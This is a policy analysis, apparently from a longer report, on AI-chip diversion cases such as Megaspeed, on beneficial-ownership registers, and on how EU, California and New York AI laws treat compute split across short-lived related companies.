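Bloomberg compared the number of chips Megaspeed imported with the data-centre capacity it appeared to have. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates smuggled compute, the comparison suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian sites held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, and Nvidia said its inspections had accounted for all the chips on site, according to Thairath Online. Subtracting installed chips from imported ones is a sensible test, but outside reporters can miss a warehouse, a delayed delivery or a whole building.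 An inspection may not reveal missing chips either if nobody compares the serial numbers with the import records.

According to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* alleged that some servers went from Malaysia to Century Litong, a Shanghai company, in violation of US export controls. The newspaper found in Chinese corporate records that a joint venture founded by Alice Huang and her husband was a key shareholder in Century Litong until 2024. It also reported that a man facing fraud charges in Singapore over shipments of Nvidia servers took part in Megaspeed's major decisions. Those charges don't name Megaspeed, and the case is still before the court.

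Reuters investigated the Shanghai end using a credit registry at China's central bank, where lenders record equipment that secures a loan or lease. Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), another repost, reports that businesses tied to Alice Huang's family and associates financed up to 764 servers and modules, worth $270 million. Century Litong alone had leases covering up to 512 servers. The entries don't establish whether the servers contained restricted chips or how they entered China. Still, they show that a lenders' registry can record what the hardware is, where it is and which company used it to raise money, none of which appears in an ordinary company register.

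Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in a statement first issued in December 2025 that US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had carried out inspections and reviews and found no illicit chip transfers. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* adds that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could settle much of the dispute if it is published with serial numbers and locations, but the law firm's assurance without those details would carry less weight because Megaspeed is its client.

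### The events of November 2026

The US inquiry into Megaspeed was not widely known until two years after it began. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In October 2025, Singapore's police confirmed their own inquiry.

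The case became a scandal in November 2026 because of reports about a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned and returned to his post 11 days later. US authorities reportedly suspected Alice Huang of spying for China. Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government, and China called the accusation groundless. The scandal has little to do with who owned the chips, but it probably explains why the two departments issued a public statement on 17 November about an open investigation. In it, they refer to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" and announce no charges against Megaspeed.

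On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending listed companies US-controlled goods without a licence. They included Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, Alibaba's Apex and affiliates in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, points out that the department gave a "significant risk" of diversion as its ground and did not state in the rule that a diversion took place. Alibaba said that listing Apex was an error and that Apex had never diverted controlled chips.

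The seven names don't include the Delaware and Australian affiliates. The listing gives "7Road International" as an alias for two of the companies, which helps a supplier whose records still use the old name. Otherwise, the government has to know every company in the group, as with the fourth sibling in Example A.

Before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Nvidia's customers in the case "obviously pass-through shell companies". That description oversimplifies Megaspeed, which had revenue, data-centre contracts and a very large customer. It fits Swiftdata better, since reporters found little sign that it had any business beyond the shares it held.

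### Intermediaries for Huawei and Inspur

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese technology company, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. US rules barred TSMC from making one for Huawei. The design matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The US put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

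The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million AI chip dies made by TSMC through intermediary companies. It attributed the number to government officials, and no published count supports it. TSMC had sold the dies to Sophgo, a chip designer that could plausibly have wanted them for itself. Sophgo had been in business for several years, so a check of its age or registration would not have raised suspicion. The connection to Huawei was discovered from the dies themselves, after Huawei had received them.

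The United States blacklisted Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in 2023. Its American subsidiary then renamed itself Aivres and kept buying Nvidia chips and exporting servers through Southeast Asia, according to OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary*. That source is an AI-generated summary of press reports from September 2026, so it is weak evidence for the details. Reuters independently reports that Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur and has sold hardware to Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, drawing on *The New York Times*, puts the value of the hardware Megaspeed bought through Aivres at as much as $2 billion.

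Aivres apparently didn't need a new company or a false owner, because a sale from Nvidia to a firm inside the United States isn't an export, and the order was no longer in Inspur's name. Neither Inspur nor Aivres answered Reuters' questions. Nvidia said it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that redirected the servers to China.

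C4ADS also found small purchases, totaling at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, in Chinese universities' procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. The sellers, which C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls opaque vendor networks, had no evident credentials and bundled the chips into much larger orders. C4ADS could count only chips that a contract named explicitly. Nobody has a reliable total for the trade as a whole. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, a range too wide to show how typical any of these companies is.

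### Shares that move when a rule arrives

On 29 September 2025 the US government announced the Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security later suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. Two days after the announcement, a British businessman on the Entity List transferred his full ownership of The Pine Estate Management to his daughter and another close associate, half each. Kharon found the transfer in UK company records. It sells data for screening customers, so it benefits when companies worry about such cases, but anyone can check the public filings.

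Nothing suggests that the company ever held chips, and the timing doesn't prove a motive, since the owner had been passing companies to relatives and associates for years. The example shows how easily an ownership test can stop applying. His recorded share went from 100 per cent to zero in one filing, and no company had to be formed or dissolved. A regulator who looked only at current shareholders would see two people who weren't on the list.

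Kharon also describes Microblox, a Beijing firm founded by the owner of another company seven days after that company was listed. The two firms had the same address and similar lines of business. Of these cases, Microblox comes closest to a company formed in response to a rule, although it sells laboratory equipment. It was still operating three years later, when a German company signed a distribution agreement with it.

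### How long the companies lasted

| Company | How long it existed | Who held title | How the link was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion joint venture | Announced in 2025; its bonds run to 2049 | The venture, for the site but not the chips | Company announcements and accounts |
| xAI's chip vehicle | Planned around a five-year lease | The vehicle | Press reports |
| CoreWeave's borrowers | Several years, while the loans are outstanding | Each borrowing subsidiary | Prospectus |
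| Megaspeed | Since 2015; renamed in 2023 | Apparently Megaspeed and its subsidiaries, with some assets pledged | Trade data, company registers and internal records |
| Sophgo | Several years before the discovery | Sophgo, on the sale from TSMC | Dismantling a Huawei processor |
| Aivres | In business before its change of name in 2023 | Aivres, until it resold the servers | Press reports on ownership and sales |

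None of these companies is known to have dissolved within months of acquiring hardware. The financing vehicles have to last as long as their debts. Companies accused of helping to divert chips also had reason to stay in business, because a supplier is more likely to trust a customer with a trading history. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Megaspeed went largely dormant in Singapore after August 2025, but it was still on the register in November 2026.

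A rule that flagged only newly formed buyers would have caught Swiftdata and the 2024 affiliates but missed Megaspeed, which was eight years old when it changed its name and business. Buyers can easily avoid such a rule by acquiring an old company. Changes of name, owner and main activity would have been better warning signs in Megaspeed's case, since all three occurred in 2023, before its assets grew ninetyfold.

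The cases are much stronger evidence of hidden owners and users than of short-lived companies. They are also a skewed sample, because reporters and investigators find companies that stay in one place long enough to leave accounts, tenants and an office to visit. In the Megaspeed case, about two years passed between the start of the US inquiry and the listing, while each company in Example B needs to exist for only 30 days.

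## Finding the people behind a company

A regulator with 30 days to find out who is behind a company can't wait for reporters to visit its registered office, but many countries require companies to name their beneficial owners to the government. Lawmakers created these requirements to fight money laundering and tax evasion, so the registers contain nothing about chips or compute. They could still link the four sibling companies in Example A, because the same person would be listed for all four.

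The international standard on company ownership information is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Since a 2022 revision, it has required governments to give their authorities quick access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date ownership information, through a register or an equally efficient alternative. A country that falls short gets a poor evaluation and may be placed on the FATF's "grey list". The standard leaves most of the details to national law, and the rules in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom are very different.

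### Who still has to file

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies in the United States to name their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, and on 14 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent.

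Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state still have to report their owners to FinCEN, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. They put the number of such companies at roughly 20,000. These companies don't have to name owners who are US persons. A Delaware company that buys 250 H100s doesn't have to file a federal ownership report, whoever owns it. States suing over the change argue that a foreign business can avoid even the remaining requirement by forming an American subsidiary, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026).

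The rules could change again because FinCEN changed only the regulations, and the Act remains in force. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia asked a court on 27 October 2026 to set the exemptions aside.

The original US rule exempted some large, established businesses that, among other conditions, could show more than $5 million in receipts for the previous year. A company formed last month could not meet that condition, so it had to report. Drafters of compute rules might copy this feature. The revenue tests in AI proposals have the opposite effect, because they exempt new companies that have no past revenue.

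The EU has adopted new rules that mostly don't apply yet. From 10 July 2027, its anti-money-laundering regulation will cover every legal entity created in the Union. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) lists the foreign entities the regulation will also cover, such as those that start a business relationship with an EU bank or win a public contract. Until then, each member state runs its register under older directives and sets many of the details itself.

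The UK has had a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. Nearly all UK companies must file, apart from some listed ones that disclose their owners elsewhere. A foreign company that rents servers in London doesn't have to file, though if it also owns land it must file with a separate register.

### What counts as ownership or control

The US, UK and EU systems each set an ownership threshold at 25 per cent and have a separate test for people who control a company in some other way. Under the US rule, a beneficial owner holds at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises "substantial control", which includes serving as a senior officer. The UK threshold is more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. A person also qualifies by having the right to appoint most of the board, or by exercising significant influence or control. The EU regulation sets its threshold at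 25 per cent or more and requires companies to check for other forms of control even when they have already found an owner. The FATF lets countries choose a threshold of up to 25 per cent.

The difference between "25 per cent or more" and "more than 25 per cent" looks trivial, but it can decide whether an owner appears at all. Suppose Anna owns 50 per cent of company B, which owns 50 per cent of company C. Her indirect stake in C is:

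50% × 50% = 25%

| Test | How it treats Anna | Beneficial owner of C? |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, from July 2027: 25 per cent or more | Multiplies the stakes and gets exactly 25 per cent | Yes |
| US rule: at least 25 per cent | Also multiplies the stakes | Yes, but C reports her only if C is a foreign company registered in a US state and she is not a US person |
| UK rule: more than 25 per cent | Counts B's shares as hers only if she has a majority stake in B | No |
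| German practice under the older EU rules: more than 25 per cent | Requires more than 50 per cent of B and doesn't allow multiplication | No |
| EU control through ownership: 50 per cent plus one share | She falls just short at B, and B falls just short at C | No |

The multiplication rule comes from the European Union's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024). If Anna held C through several chains, C would add together the results from each chain. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, a law-firm commentary, calls this a significant change. In Germany, for example, thresholds apply at each level and companies may not multiply stakes from different levels, according to Deloitte Legal.

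Anna might still count as a beneficial owner under one of the broader control tests. The EU regulation defines control as the ability to exercise significant influence and "impose relevant decisions". With half of B, she can block decisions, but to impose them she would need something more, such as a side agreement with the other shareholder or a relative who votes as she asks.

The UK register may also lead to Anna indirectly. If B is a UK company, C names B as its owner, and B's entry names Anna because she directly holds more than a quarter of it. But if B is an unlisted foreign company, the register may not lead beyond C. If someone holds the other half of C in the same way, C could lawfully report that it has nobody to register.

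If Anna buys one more share of B, she has a majority and becomes a beneficial owner of C under every test in the table except the last. Under that test, she would control B but not C. The EU regulation has a further rule for this mixed case: a person who controls B is a beneficial owner of any company in which B holds at least 25 per cent.

Multiplying stakes can also miss a controlling owner. Someone who owns 60 per cent of B, which holds 30 per cent of C, has an indirect stake of only 18 per cent but decides how B votes its entire 30 per cent. The UK rule and the EU's mixed rule would both cover this case. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) uses the same percentages, with a trust in the middle, and concludes that the 18 per cent stake doesn't make the person an owner. A compute regulator should therefore combine multiplication with a test of control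 at each level. The Affiliates Rule in US export controls uses a 50 per cent threshold instead.

Even a perfect ownership test won't identify who uses the hardware. Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that paid Megaspeed billions of dollars in advance, was a customer, so it wouldn't appear on any of these registers unless its contracts also gave it control over Megaspeed's decisions. Even then, the register would name a person behind Apex rather than Apex itself. If a listed group with no controlling shareholder owns a company, the register may name only managers.

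### A company that exists for 30 days

Whether an ownership register records one of the companies in Example B in time depends mainly on when the first report is due.

| | First report | Later changes | Record after dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None for US companies; 30 days after registration for foreign ones | 30 days | Five years under the Act, but FinCEN plans to delete most reports |
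| EU regulation, from July 2027 | "Without undue delay" after creation | 28 days | Five years, with a named person responsible |
| United Kingdom | With the application to form the company | 14 days | Public, normally for 20 years |
| FATF Recommendation 24 | Left to each country | A reasonable period, such as a month | At least five years |

FinCEN says in its published answers that short-lived companies must still report "no matter how quickly they cease to exist". A company created or registered since the start of 2025 had 30 days to report after receiving notice of its creation or registration. For instance, a company that received notice on 1 March and dissolved on 25 March would still owe a report by 31 March. The company should arrange the filing while it still exists, but the person it authorises can submit the report after it has dissolved. This is good drafting because the duty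 begins when the company does, so dissolving before the deadline does not remove it.

The answer now applies to very few companies. The same document opens with a warning to disregard any guidance on reporting by US companies. A foreign company that registers in a US state must still report, but only its non-US owners. Withdrawing the registration before the 30 days are up doesn't remove this duty. A foreign company that only rents cloud capacity from abroad may never need to register in a state, in which case it has no duty to report.

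Enforcing the duty against a dissolved company would also be awkward. The penalties apply to anyone who wilfully causes a failure to report and to anyone who is a senior officer when the failure occurs. A company that dissolved on 25 March has no officers on 31 March, so prosecutors would probably have to prove that a particular person caused the failure. A company that reports and then dissolves within the 30 days doesn't have to tell FinCEN that it has dissolved, so the database wouldn't reliably show which companies were short-lived.

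The UK system largely avoids the timing problem, because the founders must name the people with significant control in the application to form the company. It is also hard to dissolve a UK company quickly. The directors can't apply to strike it off if it has traded in the previous three months, and once they apply, the registrar must publish a notice and wait at least two months. A company that trained a model for 30 days would remain on the register for several months afterwards, though its owners could abandon it and stop answering letters.

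Changes of ownership leave a smaller gap. If the founder sells the shares on day 20, the notice of the sale may not be due until day 34, after the training run has ended. The register would list the founder as the owner for the whole run. The founder's name would still be a useful lead if the founder were a real person whom the regulator could find.

The EU regulation gives companies 28 days to report changes but sets no fixed limit for the first report, which the European Union's *Article 63 Obligations of legal entities* (2024) requires "without undue delay" after the entity's creation. A company that dissolved after 30 days without reporting would struggle to defend itself, but one that dissolved after ten days might have a defence. A fixed limit of a few days would be clearer, and a requirement to file at formation would be clearer still.

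A short-lived company also needs a way to pay. In the EU, a bank must generally verify the identity of a customer and its beneficial owner before starting a business relationship. American banks must also collect ownership information from most companies that open an account, and the August 2026 rule left that duty in place. A company that sends $48 million to a data-centre operator will therefore usually have named an owner to its bank, even if it never named one to a government. To get that name, a regulator would first have to learn which bank the company used.

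### Who checks the name and who can see it

For most of their history, ownership registers recorded whatever companies reported. The person who files a US report certifies that it is true, correct and complete, and FinCEN accepts this without routinely checking who owns the company. Until 2024, Companies House, the UK registrar, had little power to question even implausible entries.

The UK made identity checks compulsory for company directors and owners on 18 November 2025. Directors of a new company must now verify their identity before the company can form. An owner who isn't a director must do so within 14 days of appearing on the register. Existing companies had a year to comply. People can verify through a government service, usually with a passport or similar document, or through an authorised agent. They then receive a personal code to use in company filings. The code should make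 it much easier for Companies House to recognise when one person owns several companies, even if the applications spell the name differently.

An identity check shows that the named person exists and agreed to be named, but not that they chose the company's business or paid for its chips. A relative with a genuine passport can pass the check while someone else gives the instructions. For The Pine Estate Management, the UK register correctly recorded the sanctioned man's daughter and the associate who took over the shares. If he had kept control of the company, the law would have required it to name him too, but if it had left him out, the filing would not have revealed his role.

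The EU relies heavily on banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties to check the register against what they know about their customers. A firm that finds an error must ask the customer to correct it within 14 days. This comparison is probably a better test of ownership than a passport check, because a bank can see who funds an account and who gives instructions for it. But cloud providers and chip dealers do not have these duties, so the companies that know most about compute have no part in correcting the register.

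Access is another difficulty for a compute regulator. Anyone can search the UK register for free, but FinCEN's database is closed to the public and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Federal agencies can use it for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and state and local police need a court's authorisation. A Commerce Department office investigating chip smuggling would probably qualify for access, but one that only collected reports on training runs might not.

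The new EU rules give the authorities responsible for fighting money laundering immediate and free access to ownership registers. The regulation's definition of a competent authority covers financial intelligence units, supervisors, and bodies that investigate money laundering and related crimes. It doesn't mention the regulators that enforce the AI Act. Lawmakers who want those regulators to use the registers should say so in the law, because waiting for another agency to forward each request could take longer than the company exists.

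### What remains after dissolution

The EU regulation has the most useful rule for dissolved companies. Someone must keep a company's ownership information for five years after it dissolves, and the company must report that person's identity and contact details to the register. A regulator investigating six months after a training run would then have someone to contact. The duty covers only ownership information, so that person wouldn't have to keep training logs or chip inventories.

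Under the older directives, the registers themselves also keep information available for between five and ten years after a company leaves the register. Cyprus allows up to ten years, according to the European e-Justice Portal (2025). The new European Union (2024) directive gives journalists and some other users access to the ownership history of entities that dissolved in the previous five years. They could use this history to look for a person who had owned several short-lived companies in a row, which a list of current owners would not show.

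FinCEN plans to delete, all at once, the about 15 million ownership reports that US companies filed before it exempted them from reporting. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) gives February 2027 as the planned date. The states suing the Treasury argue that the deletion would breach federal record-keeping rules. The Corporate Transparency Act requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a company terminates.

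Some of those records could be relevant to tracking AI chips. Megaspeed's Delaware affiliate was formed in 2024, when new companies ordinarily had 90 days to report their owners to FinCEN. FinCEN may therefore hold a report naming the affiliate's owners, unless the affiliate was exempt or ignored the rule. Nobody outside the government can check whether that report exists. The deletion would cover reports by US companies even if their owners live abroad.

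### Evidence on whether the duties work

The best-known test of ownership rules is a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their affairs confidential. FATF standards required the firms to identify their customers, which in the study meant asking for certified identity documents.

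The researchers randomly assigned firms different versions of the email, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. The basic version came from a consultant in a low-risk country. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules or possible penalties, offered extra money for confidentiality, or gave the customer a profile that suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent didn't ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent that asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in wealthy countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Reminding firms of the rules made them no more likely to comply, but offering a premium made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. The last result is the most worrying for compute accounting, since anyone who can pay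 $48 million for a month of chips can afford a generous fee for forming a company.

The percentages exclude the many firms that never replied. Some of those may have recognised a suspicious request and ignored it, so the share of all firms willing to form an anonymous company may have been lower. The exchanges also ended before any payment, and a firm might have asked for documents later. The experiment predates the UK's register, and by longer still the UK's requirement for identity checks. It is strong evidence that written standards alone do little, but it can't show how well today's registers work.

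*The Companies We Keep* (2018), by the campaign group Global Witness, analysed UK register data on about four million companies. It found some 4,000 listed owners under the age of two and more than 335,000 companies that declared no beneficial owner. Some of those declarations were probably correct, since a company with five equal shareholders has nobody above the 25 per cent threshold. The entries for infants are harder to explain. Simple automatic checks would have caught many of them, but wouldn't catch a plausible adult fronting for somebody else.

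*Catch Me If You Can* (2023), by Arun Advani and colleagues, examines the UK's separate register for foreign companies that own property. Information on the ultimate owners was missing or closed to the public for 71 per cent of about 152,000 properties. Trusts accounted for many of the gaps. The register held details of some trusts that the public couldn't see, so the 71 per cent figure applies to outsiders, and a government investigator would have found more.

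Such problems appear to be widespread. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 52 per cent of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 per cent were preventing the misuse of companies effectively. In 2024 it raised its rating of US compliance with Recommendation 24, largely because of the reporting duty that FinCEN has since removed for US companies.

None of these studies shows whether identity checks make a register's ownership claims more accurate. The UK checks are too recent to evaluate, and the most important errors are the hardest to count because researchers would have to learn the true owner from another source. For now, a compute regulator should treat a register entry as a lead to check against payments and contracts.

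### Privacy and cost

In November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened ownership registers to the general public. An owner and a company from Luxembourg had brought the cases. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim and that transparency could help. But it held that letting anyone look up an owner seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went further than strictly necessary. It noted that once the information is public, people can copy and spread it, and owners have little defence against abuse. Luxembourg and several other countries closed their public registers within days.

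The ruling left official access intact, and the court recognised that journalists and organisations working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. The 2024 directive builds on this by presuming that they have such an interest. Under the European Union's *Article 13 Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition* (2024), the register checks an applicant's occupation or function. Applicants in these groups don't have to prove a suspicion about a particular company.

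A regulator with its own access could do its job under these rules. The bigger problem may be losing the outsiders who tell the regulator where to look. Much of what is public about Megaspeed comes from reporters who followed names from one company to the next, often before they knew what they would find. Requiring a stated purpose for access can slow that kind of search. The UK's approach is a reasonable compromise. It keeps owners' names public but hides their home addresses and full dates of birth, and it lets people at risk apply for more protection.

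The American debate has been more about cost and data security. The small-business lobby NFIB argues in *More than 100 associations join a coalition to support destroying sensitive data* (2026) that a federal database of owners' personal details is a target for hackers. The Treasury says that the exemption will save billions of dollars a year and that "indiscriminate collection" would not give investigators highly valuable information. Two local prosecutors who are suing to stop the deletion of the records reply that nobody can predict which companies will need scrutiny, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Without the records, they argue, investigators must subpoena one bank after another.

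Both sides have a point, because the cost per company is small but there are so many companies. FinCEN estimated in 2022 that a business with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report, and that the total for all companies would be more than $20 billion in the first year. In the UK, the business department's 2019 review put the median cost of complying with the ownership register at £125 per company.

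The cost objection is much weaker if the duty applies only to companies that hold or rent large amounts of compute. One sibling in Example A spends $7.5 million on chips, so even a report that cost $2,500 would add only about 0.03 per cent to that. The prosecutors' difficulty is also smaller, because a large order for chips is a reason to ask who owns the buyer. The duty would not apply to corner shops, but it would still cover a month-old company with 250 H100s.

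## Adding up related companies under AI laws

An ownership register may show that one person owns three companies, but their compute counts as one total only if an AI law requires adding it up. The main AI laws count compute by model, so it hardly matters how many companies shared the training. But they place the duties on a developer or provider, which can be hard to identify when several companies took part.

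Example B, in which Companies 1, 2 and 3 run one cluster in turn, shows both effects. We assume that one woman owns all three. Each company performs about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in its 30 days, and the finished model takes 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

### The EU rule follows the product

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that this count covers all work to improve the model before release. The count doesn't depend on which company did the work, so a regulator can add up the compute from all three months of Example B, which comes to ten times the threshold.

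The duties apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If Company 3 sells the model in the EU, it is the provider. If the owner forms a Company 4 that only handles sales, Company 4 is the provider, because it had the model developed. The provider's technical documentation must state the compute used for training, so the seller needs figures from all three companies, including any that have dissolved. Placing the duty on the seller is sensible because customers have to be able to find the company that sells a model.

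It works less well for early warning. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A single developer planning a 90-day run would know from the start that its model will meet the threshold. In Example B, Company 1 crosses 10^25 on its ninth day but can argue that it isn't a provider, because it will never sell anything. Company 3 would have to notify, presumably within two weeks of taking over the checkpoint, but by then training has been running for two months.

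The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models partly cover shared development. If a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself, which the Commission decides case by case. This approach suits universities and firms that cooperate openly, and it might also fit three sister companies, whose owner would be the obvious coordinator.

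A different rule applies when one company modifies a model that another has released. Under the guidelines, the modifying company becomes a provider if the compute it uses for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". If each company in Example B published its checkpoint and the next one downloaded it, Company 2 would use as much compute as went into the model it downloaded, and Company 3 would use half as much, so both would become providers.

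To keep every later company under a third, the owner would need five companies instead of three. Company 1 would train as before, and four successors would each add just under a third:

3.4 × 10^25 × (4/3)^4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Formally, only Company 1 would then be a provider, and it would have dissolved months earlier. The Commission wouldn't have to accept this. Under the guidelines, the one-third test is indicative, and later work by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. Companies with one owner and one plan would struggle to show that they weren't working on each other's behalf. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

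The Act has no minimum revenue for these duties, so they apply to a new company from its first day. Past revenue affects only the maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. For a company with no preceding year, the maximum is €15 million, roughly a tenth of what the run in Example B cost, and even that could be hard to collect.

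### Whose compute counts in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which uses nearly the same definitions, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original New York bill was too broad and vague, so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law.

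Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). On a natural reading, the total includes the work of Companies 1 and 2. The model in Example B passes 10^26 on day 88, Company 3's 28th day.

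It is much less clear that the model has a developer. A frontier developer is a person who trained, or began training, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold. Company 3 used about a third of that amount. Company 1 began the training but intended to stop after 30 days.

A lawyer for the state could reply that the threshold already includes the original run, so Company 3 inherits its predecessors' compute. But on that reading, the clause about the person's own use would have little effect. The clause is probably there so that a start-up doesn't become a frontier developer by spending a weekend fine-tuning someone else's published frontier model. Legislators therefore can't just delete it to cover Company 3.

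Both laws use the word "affiliate" in the revenue test but not in the compute test. Lawmakers could add affiliates to the compute test too. If a person's compute included that of its past and present affiliates, Company 3 would be a frontier developer and the start-up would not.

New York could also reach the same result because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Three companies that pass a checkpoint along under one owner's plan fit those words well, and together they are a person that used 1.03 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 appears to have no matching definition, so California would have a harder case. It could argue that the owner herself is the developer, since she is a person who began the training and intended to use the full amount through her companies. The state would need evidence of that intention, such as three rental contracts that she negotiated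 together.

### A new company and last year's revenue

Most of the demanding duties in both states apply only to a large frontier developer, meaning a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The two states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

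For a company formed this year, the result depends entirely on who controls it.

| Who controls the new company | Is it a large frontier developer? |
|---|---|
| A technology group with $50 billion in revenue | Yes, from its first day |
| A woman who also owns a supermarket chain with $600 million in revenue | Yes, because she controls both companies |
| A wealthy man who holds only minority stakes in other firms | Probably not, unless his investment income counts as gross revenue |
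| No one, because ten funds each hold a minority stake | No, however much money they put in |

The supermarket case shows that the definition is well drafted, since it covers companies owned by the same person even when they have no parent company. The serious gap is in the last row. Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up founded in 2024, reportedly raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. Under these laws, a company like this could train a frontier model and still not count as a large frontier developer.

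Measuring revenue over the previous calendar year also delays when a company counts as large. A company formed in February 2027 that earned $600 million by December would not count as large until 1 January 2028, and one that closed before then would never count as large on its own revenue. The definitions also don't set a date for deciding which companies are affiliates. If a group closes or sells a profitable subsidiary in December, the developer could argue in January that the subsidiary is no longer an affiliate and that its revenue doesn't count. Counting every company that was an affiliate at any time during the year would rule out that argument.

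New York's original text could have covered new companies with no past revenue, because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The run in Example B costs about $143 million, so the three companies would have exceeded that threshold together but not separately, at $48 million each. Mondaq expected both versions to exclude start-ups. That is true of ordinary start-ups, but the original text would have covered a new company that spent $143 million on one model, while the revenue test would not.

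A frontier developer that isn't large must still publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply to large developers, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

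### What New York's registration requires about owners

On 10 November 2026, New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register before 1 January 2027, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services runs the portal. Neither California's law nor the EU AI Act requires developers to identify their owners in this way.

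The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains the statutory requirements. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list:

- everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, and
- everyone who held such a stake during the past five years, in the company or its predecessors.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only current holders of 50 per cent or more, and most publicly traded companies have no such holder. Every developer must also give its business names, its addresses and three contacts.

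The best part of a New York disclosure statement is the five-year history, which would keep the former owner of The Pine Estate Management listed for five years after he gave up his shares. Including predecessors also matters, because otherwise a new company could take over an old one's business and start with no former owners listed. The 5 per cent threshold is far lower than the 25 per cent in most ownership registers.

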